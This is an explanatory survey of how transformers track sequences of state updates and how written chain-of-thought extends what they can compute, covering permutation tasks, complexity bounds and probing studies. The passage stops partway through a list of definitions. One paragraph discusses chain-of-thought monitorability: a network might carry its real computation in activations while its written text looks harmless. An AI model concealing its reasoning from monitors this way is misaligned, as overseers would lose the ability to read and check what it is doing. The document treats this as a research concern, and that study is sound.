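# Chain-of-thought as written memory for tracking long sequences of state updates

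## State tracking, transformers and written intermediate steps

State tracking is the task of working out what is true after a sequence of events, each of which changes the state left by the earlier ones. A person does this when following the ball in a shell game. Large language models need to do it to follow a long story, keep up with a chess game or predict what a piece of code will print. Nearly all of the leading models are transformers, neural networks that run their input through a fixed number of layers for each word or piece of a word they produce. This makes them poorly suited to tracking sequences of events that can be any length. Since 2021, a common remedy has been to let the model write out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

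### Five objects and three swaps

A row of five objects starts in the order ABCDE. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping those in places 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, and swapping those in places 1 and 3 after that gives ACBDE.

The *state* is the order of the row at a given moment or, more generally, the facts that hold after the events so far. An *update* is one event that changes the state, here one swap. The three swaps form an *update chain* because each acts on the result of the one before. The final swap exchanges B and A only because of the earlier swaps; on the original row, it would have exchanged A and C. The order of the updates also matters, since reversing the first two swaps gives CABDE instead of BCADE.

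All of this fits in one equation:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here sₜ is the state after t updates, xₜ is the update at step t, and f is a fixed rule that gives the new state from the old one. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) uses the same equation for any process that evolves in response to outside input. If the number of possible states is finite, the equation describes a *finite automaton*. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a finite automaton by its set of inputs, set of states, starting state and transition rule. The row of five objects is a finite automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the objects, and ten possible inputs, one for each pair of places.

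Many tasks that look unrelated have this form.

| Task | State | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in a row | the current order | a swap of two places |
| Parity | even or odd | the next binary digit |
| Chess | the piece on each square | a move |
| Program variables | the value of each variable | an assignment |
| Objects in boxes | the contents of each box | put, remove or move |

The simplest example of state tracking is parity, which means determining whether a binary sequence has an even or odd number of ones. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare it to a room with one light switch, where a 1 flips the switch and a 0 leaves it alone. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, the model has to work out the board from the moves, as a game engine would, but does not have to play well. A variable task in *Latent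 Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) starts with a = 1 and b = 2, then runs a = a + b, b = b + a and b = b + 3, which gives a = 3 and b = 8. Using the old value of a in the second assignment would give a final value of b = 6.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes in ordinary English what seven boxes contain and how their contents change. For example, a peach starts in Box 1 and an apple in Box 0. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, removes a jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1, which now holds the peach, the watch and the apple.

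In algebra, the abstract form of this problem is the *word problem* of a group. A group is a set of operations that one can perform in succession and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which mathematicians call S5. The word problem is to multiply out a sequence of these operations, which means finding the single operation with the same effect. The three swaps above multiply out to one swap of places 2 and 3, since they turn ABCDE into ACBDE.

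S5 turns up constantly in this literature because so much else translates into it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, point out that simulating a finite automaton and evaluating a Boolean expression both reduce to tracking rearrangements of five or more objects. Merrill and colleagues went in the other direction and turned each element of S5 into a fixed sequence of chess moves. A system that can always work out the board from the start and end squares of the moves can therefore solve S5 too. (Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the job easier.)

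Some updates are much easier to track than a swap. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by what they do to variables in a program: set a constant once, overwrite a value, change a value by reference to itself (x = x + 3), or exchange two variables. With plain overwriting, only the last assignment to x matters. With increments, every update matters, and with exchanges, the value of one variable also depends on the history of another. Overwriting cannot be undone, so the algebra must extend from groups to monoids, which do not require an inverse for every operation. State tracking is still a weakness of even the strongest models in late 2026. In the benchmark's tests, frontier Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled constants and overwriting well, but on increments and exchanges their accuracy fell as the sequences grew, to almost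 nothing on the hardest problems.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers.

Each layer has two parts. *Attention* can copy information from earlier positions, for example from the position of the second swap to that of the third. The *feed-forward block*, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time, using the information already there. Each position has a running vector, which both parts read from and add their results to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel. It is the sum of the token's original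 vector and everything the layers have added since, and does no processing itself. Information stays in it unless a later layer removes it.

After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to predict the next token. One run through all the layers is a *single pass*. To produce longer text, the model appends each new token to its input and makes another pass.

Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention in layer 10 can use layer 9's output at earlier positions, but not the output of any higher layer. If a model works out in layer 40 that the row now reads BCADE, layer 5 at the next position cannot use that result. Each new state that depends on the previous one has to be computed in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many successive updates the model can compute this way, although some problems allow clever ways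 around the limit.

A *recurrent network*, by contrast, keeps one vector, the hidden state, and combines it with each new input to get the next hidden state: hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). This is the state-tracking equation with different letters. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) note in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a recurrent network can therefore simulate any finite automaton if g can represent the transition rule. In the swap example, the network would read "swap 1 and 2" and change its hidden state from a code for ABCDE to a code for BACDE. It would then no longer need the instruction.

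A recurrent network also cannot go back to earlier updates. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* that it must work each update into its hidden state when the update arrives. A transformer can access the whole history and recompute the state from scratch at any point, so it has no built-in pressure to maintain a running state. Transformers still became dominant, largely because they can process every position of a training text in parallel, while a recurrent network has to go through the text in order.

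### From scratchpads to chain of thought

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed part of language models' trouble with long addition and predicting program output to answering in a single pass, which gives a hard problem the same number of layers as an easy one. They kept the architecture unchanged and trained models to write their working in text they called a *scratchpad*. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad held the sum of the units with a carry of 1, then the sum of the tens with that carry added, then the answer. Models trained on numbers of up to eight digits failed completely on nine and ten digits without a scratchpad, but with one, larger models did better on these longer sums than smaller models.

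For Python programs, the scratchpad listed each line as it ran, together with the values of the local variables afterwards. This has the same structure as the swap example, with lines of code in place of swaps. On small synthetic programs, the scratchpad raised accuracy after training from 20% to 41.5%. But on programs written by people, with only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad model got 5% right, compared with 10% for a model that answered directly.

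Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then found that a large enough model needs no special training to write intermediate steps, because it can imitate a few worked examples in its prompt. With eight examples, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, achieved the best score at the time on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Developers later trained models to write such steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish models that reason step by step only when prompted from *reasoning models*, which learn by reinforcement to reason at length before they answer. That training rewards the final answer and shapes the steps only indirectly, so it does not in itself require the steps to be correct or readable.

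Writing helps with state tracking because each token the model produces is fed back in at the first layer. Once the letters BCADE are in the text, the result from layer 40 that layer 5 could not use is available to every layer. Korbak and colleagues stress that in a transformer this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a virtual recurrent network whose hidden state is text. Unlike in a real recurrent network, the old states remain in the text, where attention can still access them.

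### Three formats for the same problem

Experiments on state tracking differ in which states the model has to output, and when. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare three formats, which look like this for the swaps:

| Format | Output for the three swaps |
|---|---|
| Answer only | ACBDE, after the whole input |
| States after the input | BACDE, BCADE, ACBDE, one after another, after the whole input |
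| A state beside each token | BACDE at the first swap, BCADE at the second, ACBDE at the third |

The two formats with intermediate states produce the same three strings but require quite different computations. When the states come after the input, each one becomes part of the text, so the model can read BACDE while it works out BCADE. When a state stands beside each input token, the model's output at the first swap is a label that is not fed back into the input. The next input token is the second swap, and the model has to find BCADE in a single pass from the start row and the swaps alone. Only states that the model has generated as text and can read again count as *written states*.

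Papers do not always give the two formats distinct names. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the format with a state beside each token "aligned chain-of-thought", and others call it state supervision or token tagging. It suits recurrent networks, whose hidden state should already hold the right answer at each token. Li, Guo and Andreas used it to study tracking without written states. Zhang and colleagues trained their chain-of-thought models on the whole input followed by the states. The amount of training data a transformer needs depends heavily on which format it gets.

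*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines models that trace a program by writing a line of code, then the values of the variables, then the next line, and so on. These models write the updates as well as the states, so they can make errors in either.

### Probes and patches

The output alone does not show whether a model holds a state internally. Researchers can test for this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a fact out of a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network. If a probe can recover BCADE from the residual stream at the second swap, on sequences it was not trained on, then the information is there. Li and colleagues caution that the model may still not use it.

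*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. For example, the original swaps end in ACBDE, while a version whose first swap exchanges places 1 and 4 ends in BCDAE. If copying one vector from the original run into the altered run changes the answer from BCDAE to ACBDE, the answer depends on information about the first swap carried by that vector.

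### What writing adds, what it depends on, what stays inside

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested whether models could track three people on a line as pairs of them swapped places. The models had to say whether one person stood to the left or right of another, so guessing would score about 0.5. After ten swaps, Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 0.52 when it answered directly and 0.84 when the prompt told it to reason in writing. The same instruction did not help GPT-3.5, which scored 0.53 without it and 0.47 with it. GPT-4o scored 1.00 with no instruction to reason. These are old models, and each figure rests on only 50 runs.

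Llama may gain from writing intermediate steps because it cannot do the task in a single pass, or only because it had not learned to. Small transformers give a clearer case. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models trained from scratch on word problems of finite groups reached an accuracy of 1 at every input length with their chain of thought, and fell to chance when the experimenters erased it.

The gain from writing intermediate states depends on whether those states are correct and whether the model uses them. Suppose a model writes BCDAE after the second swap, when the true state is BCADE. If it applies the last swap to the state it wrote, it will answer DCBAE. If it gives the correct answer, ACBDE, it must have got that answer from something other than the written state. A *correct step* is a written state that matches the true one, while a *causally used step* is a written state whose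 alteration changes what the model does next. A chain of thought can have either property without the other.

GPT-4o's score suggests that a fair amount of tracking stays inside the network, at least for three people and ten swaps, if the model really did answer without writing out intermediate steps. Korbak and colleagues care about how much stays inside for safety reasons. When a task is hard enough that a transformer must use its text as working memory, a human or an automatic monitor can hope to read what the system is doing. If the activations can carry the whole computation, the text may look harmless whatever the network is computing.

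## Tracking a state in a single pass

The number of updates a model can follow without writing depends first on its number of layers, because computing each state from the previous one requires a higher layer. Li and colleagues describe this as an algorithm in which the vector at each position starts with only that position's swap. Layer 1 computes the state at position 1, layer 2 copies that state to position 2 and applies the next swap there, and so on, so the state after t updates appears at layer t or higher. At position 50, the first 49 layers can only pass the fiftieth swap upwards, because the state it acts on has not been computed yet.

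A model that works this way runs out of layers on long sequences. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it could track at most 96 swaps, and fewer if an update takes more than one layer.

### Combining updates in pairs

A model does not have to process the updates in order, though. Two swaps amount to a single rearrangement, which one can work out without knowing the row it will act on. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 always moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the object in place 3 to place 2, and the object in place 1 to place 3. The five digits 23145 record this rearrangement, with each digit giving the place an object comes from.

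Adding the swaps 4–5, 3–4, 1–5, 2–4 and 2–5 to the three from before (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) makes eight. Applied one at a time, the first three turn ABCDE into ACBDE, as before, and the next five turn that into ACBED, ACEBD, DCEBA, DBECA and finally DAECB. Combining neighboring swaps in pairs, and then combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left, gives the same final order in three rounds.

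| Swaps | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, then 2–3 | 23145 | 13254 | 41532 |
| 1–3, then 4–5 | 32154 | | |
| 3–4, then 1–5 | 52431 | 51423 | |
| 2–4, then 2–5 | 15324 | | |

To combine 23145 with 32154, we read each digit of the later rearrangement, 32154, as a position in the earlier one. The first digit is 3, and the third digit of 23145 is 1. The next digit is 2, and the second digit of 23145 is 3. Continuing this way gives 13254. In round 3, combining 13254 with 51423 in the same way gives 41532. Applied to ABCDE, 41532 gives DAECB, the same row that the eight separate steps produced.

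The four combinations in round 1 do not depend on each other, so one layer can compute them all at once. The method works because composing updates is associative, meaning that (ab)(cd) gives the same result as ((ab)c)d. The updates can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. This procedure is called an *associative scan*. Many of its intermediate results are combined updates rather than states. For example, the entry 51423 records what swaps five to eight do to any row, and the model can compute it before it has the row those swaps act on.

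In a transformer, attention can fetch the pieces. Write c(t, l) for the combined update at position t after layer l. Then

c(t, l) = c(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · c(t, l − 1)

with the earlier updates on the left. Position 8 reads from position 7 in the first layer, from position 6 in the second and from position 4 in the third, after which it covers all eight swaps. (Where the formula points to before the start of the sequence, the position keeps what it has.) All the other positions do the same in parallel, so the model gets the state after every update and not only after the last. This takes 17 combinations for eight swaps, against eight steps one at a time. But a transformer can do many operations side by side in one layer, so the extra work costs it no depth.

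Each round doubles the number of original updates that a combined update can cover, so after k rounds it covers up to 2ᵏ of them. Covering n updates therefore takes a depth of log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

| Updates | Layers, one update at a time | Layers, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 |

Twelve layers would cover 4,096 updates at one round per layer. Li and colleagues cite two theoretical papers for the general result that a depth of order log n is enough for such problems: *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, by Liu and colleagues, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2024), by Merrill and Sabharwal.

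The scan requires a compact description of a block of updates. This is easy for five objects, since there are 120 possible rearrangements, one for each order of the row. For an arbitrary finite automaton, the description is a table that lists the final state for every possible starting state. That table has two entries for parity, but a million for an automaton with a million states and no structure to exploit.

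### The limit for a fixed number of layers

The scan still needs a few more layers as the input grows, but a trained model has a fixed number. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal argue in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that probably no method can track S5, the rearrangements of five objects, over inputs of any length with a fixed number of layers. Their argument compares transformers with circuits.

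A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a polynomial number of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least a fixed number of them are 1. *NC1* allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but its AND and OR gates take only two inputs each. A logarithmic-depth tree of these two-input gates can compute the output of a threshold gate, so every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

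The first premise is that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each value in the network has a number of bits proportional to log n. A layer mostly adds, multiplies and compares these values, which threshold gates can do in constant depth, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. The precision assumption is generous, since real models use a fixed number of bits however long the input is. Some limit on precision is necessary, because a value with unlimited bits could hold the entire input.

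The other premise is a theorem David Barrington published in 1986, which shows that the word problem of S5 is NC1-complete, so every problem in NC1 can be translated into multiplying out a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. His proof relies on building an AND gate out of rearrangements. Let a and b be two rearrangements, and let a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ be the ones that undo them. The logical expression "x and y" becomes the sequence a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹, with a and a⁻¹ left out if x is false, and b and b⁻¹ left out if y is false. If either is false, the remaining rearrangements cancel and the objects end in their original order. If both are true, the product a·b·a⁻¹·b⁻¹ can change their order, because the result depends on the sequence in which rearrangements are applied. With five objects, one can choose a and b so that this product is a rearrangement of the same type, which the next gate can use.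 Each layer of gates makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a sequence of polynomial length. With four or fewer objects, the construction fails because repeating this step eventually gives a product that leaves the order unchanged.

If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the S5 word problem at every length, that problem would be in TC0. Since every problem in NC1 can be translated into it, all of NC1 would then be in TC0, and the two classes would be equal. So unless TC0 = NC1, a single pass through a fixed number of layers must fail on S5 at some length. The argument doesn't determine that length, so a model that was right on every sequence of up to a million swaps would not contradict it.

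Most complexity theorists think that TC0 and NC1 differ, but they have no proof. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, last verified on 10 August 2026, lists the separation as unproved. According to the entry, a threshold circuit of depth d that computes parity needs at least n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires, with c about 2.41. At depth 10 the exponent is roughly 1.00015, which is barely more than one wire per digit. But a bound of this form for an NC1-complete problem, if it held for every c above 1, would prove that the two classes differ.

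In early December 2026, the limit on transformers very likely still rested on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 are different. Anthropic had released a proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post of 24 November, that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1. Widely used assumptions can also turn out to be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, and many hardness results depended on it. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts.

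### Why parity escapes the limit

Parity is also a word problem, but one in which order does not matter. Threshold gates can solve it in two layers by counting the ones and checking whether the count is even. In the first layer, one gate outputs 1 if the sequence contains at least one 1, another does so if it contains at least two, and so on. The second layer adds and subtracts these outputs in turn, which gives 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. A longer sequence needs more gates, but still only two layers.

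A problem can depend on the order of its updates and still be in TC0. Li and colleagues show this for S3, the rearrangements of three objects. Each rearrangement is a rotation of the row, possibly combined with a swap, and moving a swap past a rotation only reverses the rotation's direction. One can therefore move all the swaps to one end and all the rotations to the other, then count the swaps modulo 2 and the rotations, with their directions, modulo 3. This kind of sorting first becomes impossible with five objects.

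A two-layer solution can still be hard to learn. Attention takes weighted averages, so if it weights 100 binary digits equally, 50 ones give an average of 0.50 and 51 give 0.51. The later layers must produce opposite answers for these two values and switch back at 0.52, and the gap between values shrinks as the sequence grows. Training also doesn't reward a method that is nearly right. With random digits, the parity of 99 of them matches the parity of all 100 half the time, so a model that leaves out one digit does no better than guessing.

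How hard this is in practice depends on what answers the model sees in training. If every position has a label, the task is trivial for the first one or two digits, and training can presumably build up from there. Some of Li and colleagues' models learned a form of parity before they learned anything else.

### What models learn when trained on permutations

Li and colleagues trained transformers on a million sequences of 100 permutations each, holding back a tenth for analysis. The models had to predict the state at each token, so their predictions were never fed back to them as input. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers. The model could not have solved the task by applying one update per layer, because each sequence had 100 permutations.

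To find out what the models did instead, the researchers predicted what probing and patching would show for each candidate method. A probe at layer 5 should recover the correct state for sequences of up to about 5 updates if the model applies one update per layer, and up to about 32 if it uses a scan.

The patching test changes the first update of a sequence, then restores the original activations from the start up to some position and checks whether the original answer returns. In the example with eight swaps, restoring position 1 is enough before the first round of a scan. Before the second round, the restoration must extend to position 2, because that position now carries information that later positions will use. Before the third round, it must extend to position 4. The required length doubles each round, whereas it would grow by one position at a time if each layer processed one update.

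The doubling pattern appeared in every kind of model they trained, for three objects as well as five. They found no evidence that any model applied one update per layer or computed the whole answer in a constant number of layers, although a constant-layer method exists for three objects. In some models, attention formed something like the tree that a scan requires, connecting positions farther and farther apart in successive layers.

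Other models worked out the parity of the final order in their early layers and used a scan for the rest. A permutation's parity is odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps to produce. The parity of the final order depends only on how many of the updates are odd, and it rules out half of the possible answers. After the eight swaps above, an even number, only 60 of the 120 orders are possible. Some of these models' attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer, concentrated on the odd permutations. The clearest such head for three objects did so at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, while the nearest equivalent in a model with a pure scan did so at 3.3%. For three objects, the vectors near the final layer formed a triangular prism, with one triangle for the odd orders and a parallel one for the even orders.

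The shortcut made the models worse at long sequences. Both types were almost perfect up to roughly the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply, but models with a pure scan generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In models with the shortcut, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full state did, so the scan for the remaining information failed first. When the researchers trained models on gradually longer sequences, only those with a pure scan could go from 25 updates to 50 without further training.

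Twelve layers should be enough for a scan over thousands of updates. These models failed on sequences not much longer than 100 updates, which suggests that what they had learned limited them well before their depth would have.

Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could switch it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to learn the pure scan if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the shortcut if they had not. Model size made little difference. Training a model on parity first pushed it towards the shortcut, while training it first to predict the next symbol in artificial documents with recurring topics always led to the pure scan.

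The evidence is strongest against the hypothesis that the models apply one update per layer. Li and colleagues note that each method would produce the patterns they looked for, but that finding those patterns does not prove a model uses the method, and that the models' actual computation is probably messier. They also leave open whether language models use anything like a scan on ordinary text.

### What pretrained models do with boxes

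Tang and colleagues studied pretrained models on that kind of text, without training them further on the task. Their box stories draw on 100 possible objects and have up to 12 operations. Each ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". If a model updated its representation of the boxes as it processed the story, the vector at that final "the" should hold the contents of all seven boxes, whichever one the sentence names.

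The vector did not hold a reliable record of which box each object was in. Probes for the location of every object, at their best layer in CodeLlama-13B, stayed below 0.3 on the objects that the story mentioned, where chance is about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. The different chance levels make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, but a score below 0.3 is still far from a usable record of the boxes. Other probes could recover which objects the story had mentioned, so the vector did hold some information about the other boxes' objects. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, gave a similar result.

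The probes showed no sign that the models updated the one relevant box step by step through their layers once they reached the question. If they had, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in lower layers and its final contents in higher ones. Instead, the probes recovered the earlier contents less accurately than the final ones, and at around the same layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel when the question comes.

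The researchers traced much of how the model does this for added objects. When the sentence about an added object appears, some attention heads link the object to its box number. When the question comes, other heads match the box number to its earlier mention and pass on the object's position, and heads in later layers retrieve the object from that position. The model handles objects that were in the box from the start in much the same way, partly with different heads.

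The model handles removal more crudely. When a story contains "Remove the jar from Box 2", the vector at "jar" carries a signal, which Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, that makes the model less likely to name a jar later. They could also read a tag at the box number, which would be a better place for it because a removal concerns only one box. But the model still left out the jar when they erased the tag at the box number, and named it again only when they erased the tag at "jar" in the early layers. The tag that the model relies on therefore marks the object as gone from every box. This causes no errors in the original test data, because no two boxes there ever hold the same kind of object.

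It predicts mistakes on stories where the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples for each of three cases, and the percentages are how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
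| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first story might confuse a reader because it asks for the removal of something that is not there. The second does not have this problem, but the larger model still got it wrong about a quarter of the time. For these two stories, erasing the tag at the best single layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures, which is fairly direct evidence linking the mistakes to the tag.

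When a removed object is put back, the model also has to take the order of events into account. Erasing the tag repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Llama rarely failed, so it must have some way to let a later addition override an earlier removal, which a global tag alone does not explain.

CodeLlama tracks state poorly, which limits what can be learned about successful tracking from its internals. On questions about non-empty boxes, it gave exactly the right contents only 2.4% to 28.5% of the time, depending on how many operations affected the box. Tang and colleagues chose it partly because it took little compute to run, and it could handle single operations well. Llama did much better with two worked examples in the prompt, reaching 91.3% accuracy for one operation and 57.3% for seven, but the probing experiments did not use that prompt.

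### Why the two studies differ

One obvious difference is that Li and colleagues' models, which combine updates through the layers, were trained to give the state at every position. The models in the box study, which look up the needed information at the end, were trained on general text, and that training did not require them to work out a box's contents before a question about it.

Tang and colleagues think the wording of the updates is the most likely explanation. "Put the watch into Box 1" names the object, but "Swap places 1 and 2" names only positions, so finding out which objects move requires knowing the effect of all the earlier swaps. In the original box stories, the last sentence that mentions an object is enough to locate it, without a chain of intermediate states. That makes the task much closer to overwriting a variable than to exchanging two. An instruction to swap the contents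 of two boxes would require such a chain, but put, remove and move instructions that name their objects do not. The box results therefore show that models avoid step-by-step tracking when they can answer without it, but don't show what the same models would do with swaps.

In the box study, the tag at the box number gets harder to read as more operations follow, while the tag at the object stays fairly stable. Tang and colleagues propose that, separately from the number of layers, chain of thought helps because writing intermediate steps breaks the story into shorter stretches, so the model has to keep its tags for less time. They did not test this. The idea fits additions better than removals, since erasing the signal at the box number changed the model's answers after a "put" but not after a "remove". If a model relies on the wrong tag for removals even when the right one is still easy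 to read, shortening the story alone will not make it switch.

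## How written states extend what a transformer can compute

A transformer that writes down every state only has to apply one update per pass. Suppose the text contains the updates m₁ to mₙ, followed by the states the model has written so far, up to qᵢ₋₁. To write the next state, qᵢ, the model finds mᵢ and qᵢ₋₁ in the text and applies the update to the state. This takes the same few layers whether i is 3 or 3,000. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) turns this idea into a proof that covers every finite automaton.

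### Reading, looking up and writing

In the swap example, the text starts with a marker at position 0, and the three swaps take up positions 1 to 3. For simplicity, each ordering of the five objects counts as one token.

| Position | Current token | Update that attention fetches | Token the model writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | swap 1–3 | none | ABCDE |
| 4 | ABCDE | swap 1–2 | BACDE |
| 5 | BACDE | swap 2–3 | BCADE |
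| 6 | BCADE | swap 1–3 | ACBDE |

The newest state is the token the model has just written, which is also its current input, so the model doesn't have to search for it. It only has to find the right update, which at position 5 is the second of the three swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction matches each written state to a swap by comparing averages. At each swap, attention averages over all earlier positions, counting the start marker as 1 and everything else as 0, which gives 1 at the first swap, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third. At each written state, attention averages the same way over only the start marker and the earlier written states. At position 5 those are the marker and ABCDE, so the average is 1/2, the same as at the second swap.

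Attention scores a pair of positions by the dot product of two vectors, so it can't test directly whether two numbers are equal. The construction therefore uses layer normalization, a standard rescaling operation in transformers, to turn each average into a vector of length 1. Two averages a and b then get the score

(1 + ab) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

which is 1 if a = b and smaller otherwise. From position 5, the three swaps score about 0.949, 1 and 0.990. The proof assumes *saturated attention*, which ignores everything except the highest score, so the model reads only the second swap.

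The feed-forward block now has BACDE and "swap 2–3" and must produce BCADE. One simple way is to have a hidden unit for each combination of a row and a swap, which makes 1,200 units. Each unit adds 1 if its row is present and 1 if its swap is present, then subtracts 1, and the block's activation function replaces any negative result with 0. The unit for BACDE and "swap 2–3" outputs 1 and adds the code for BCADE to the residual stream, while all the others output 0.

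This lookup table is part of the model's weights. The activations only have to hold one state and one update, whereas in a scan they have to represent whole blocks of updates.

Each written state goes back in at the first layer, so a 12-layer model that writes 1,000 states can compute the last one through a chain of up to 12,000 layers, although no single pass goes through more than 12. This is slower than a scan, which needs only one pass. Writing the states takes about 1,000 passes, which the model has to run one after another over a growing text.

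### How much the number of written tokens matters

Merrill and Sabharwal define t(n) as the number of tokens a model may write before it answers an input of length n. Which problems the model can solve depends on how fast t(n) grows.

| Tokens written | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC0, under common assumptions |
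| proportional to n | at least those of every finite automaton |
| polynomial in n | exactly the class P |

The linear case follows from the construction above, which writes one state per update, plus one or two tokens for the start state and the final answer. The construction works for S5, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track at every length in a single pass unless TC0 = NC1.

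Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that a model writing a logarithmic number of tokens stays within *log-space*, the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n. That class contains S5, so their bound left open whether so few tokens could be enough to solve it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) closed this gap in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* for models with logarithmic precision and fixed-point numbers, showing that they stay in TC0.

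The argument is that a short text has few possible versions. If a model writes ten binary tokens, it can produce only 1,024 texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether each token is the one the model would write after the preceding tokens. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs the corresponding answer. For an input of length n, a logarithmic number of tokens allows only polynomially many texts, so the circuit stays small enough for TC0. With 1,000 binary tokens, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, which is too many to check this way.

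P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal show that polynomially many tokens are enough for all of P by having a transformer simulate a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token per machine step. It can't copy the whole tape at each step, so the token records only what changed: the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

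A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing a note for each step, then using those notes to work out what a tape cell contains. Suppose the machine writes 1 in cell 0 and moves right, then writes 0 in cell 1 and moves left. The transformer adds up the two moves to find that the machine is back at cell 0. The most recent note about that cell is from the first step, so the cell contains 1. Because the tape's contents are spread across many notes, the tracked state can be much larger than any single token. An ordinary computer can run the transformer in polynomial time, so a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens cannot solve problems outside P.

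Turing machines are slow because they move along the tape one cell at a time. Searching a graph takes about n steps on a computer that can jump to any memory location, but simulating a Turing machine that does the search may need about n² written tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that need fewer tokens. For a program that runs for t instructions, the number of tokens they write per instruction grows only as the square of log(n + t), although their vectors have to grow at the same rate.

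These proofs assume a somewhat idealized transformer with saturated attention and precision that grows with the logarithm of the total text length. It can also apply layer normalization to a chosen part of a vector, whereas standard models normalize the whole vector. The Turing machine proof also needs attention to exclude the current position, so that a search for the last visit to a cell finds an earlier one. The upper bounds hold with or without the last two changes.

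### Writing out a circuit gate by gate

Li, Liu and colleagues use circuits in place of automata and Turing machines. They define CoT[T(n), d(n), s(n), e(n)] as the class of problems that transformers with a constant number of layers can solve on inputs of length n within four limits, each up to a constant factor:

- T(n) is the number of tokens the model writes.
- d(n) is the length of the vector at each position.
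- s(n) is the number of bits of precision in each number.
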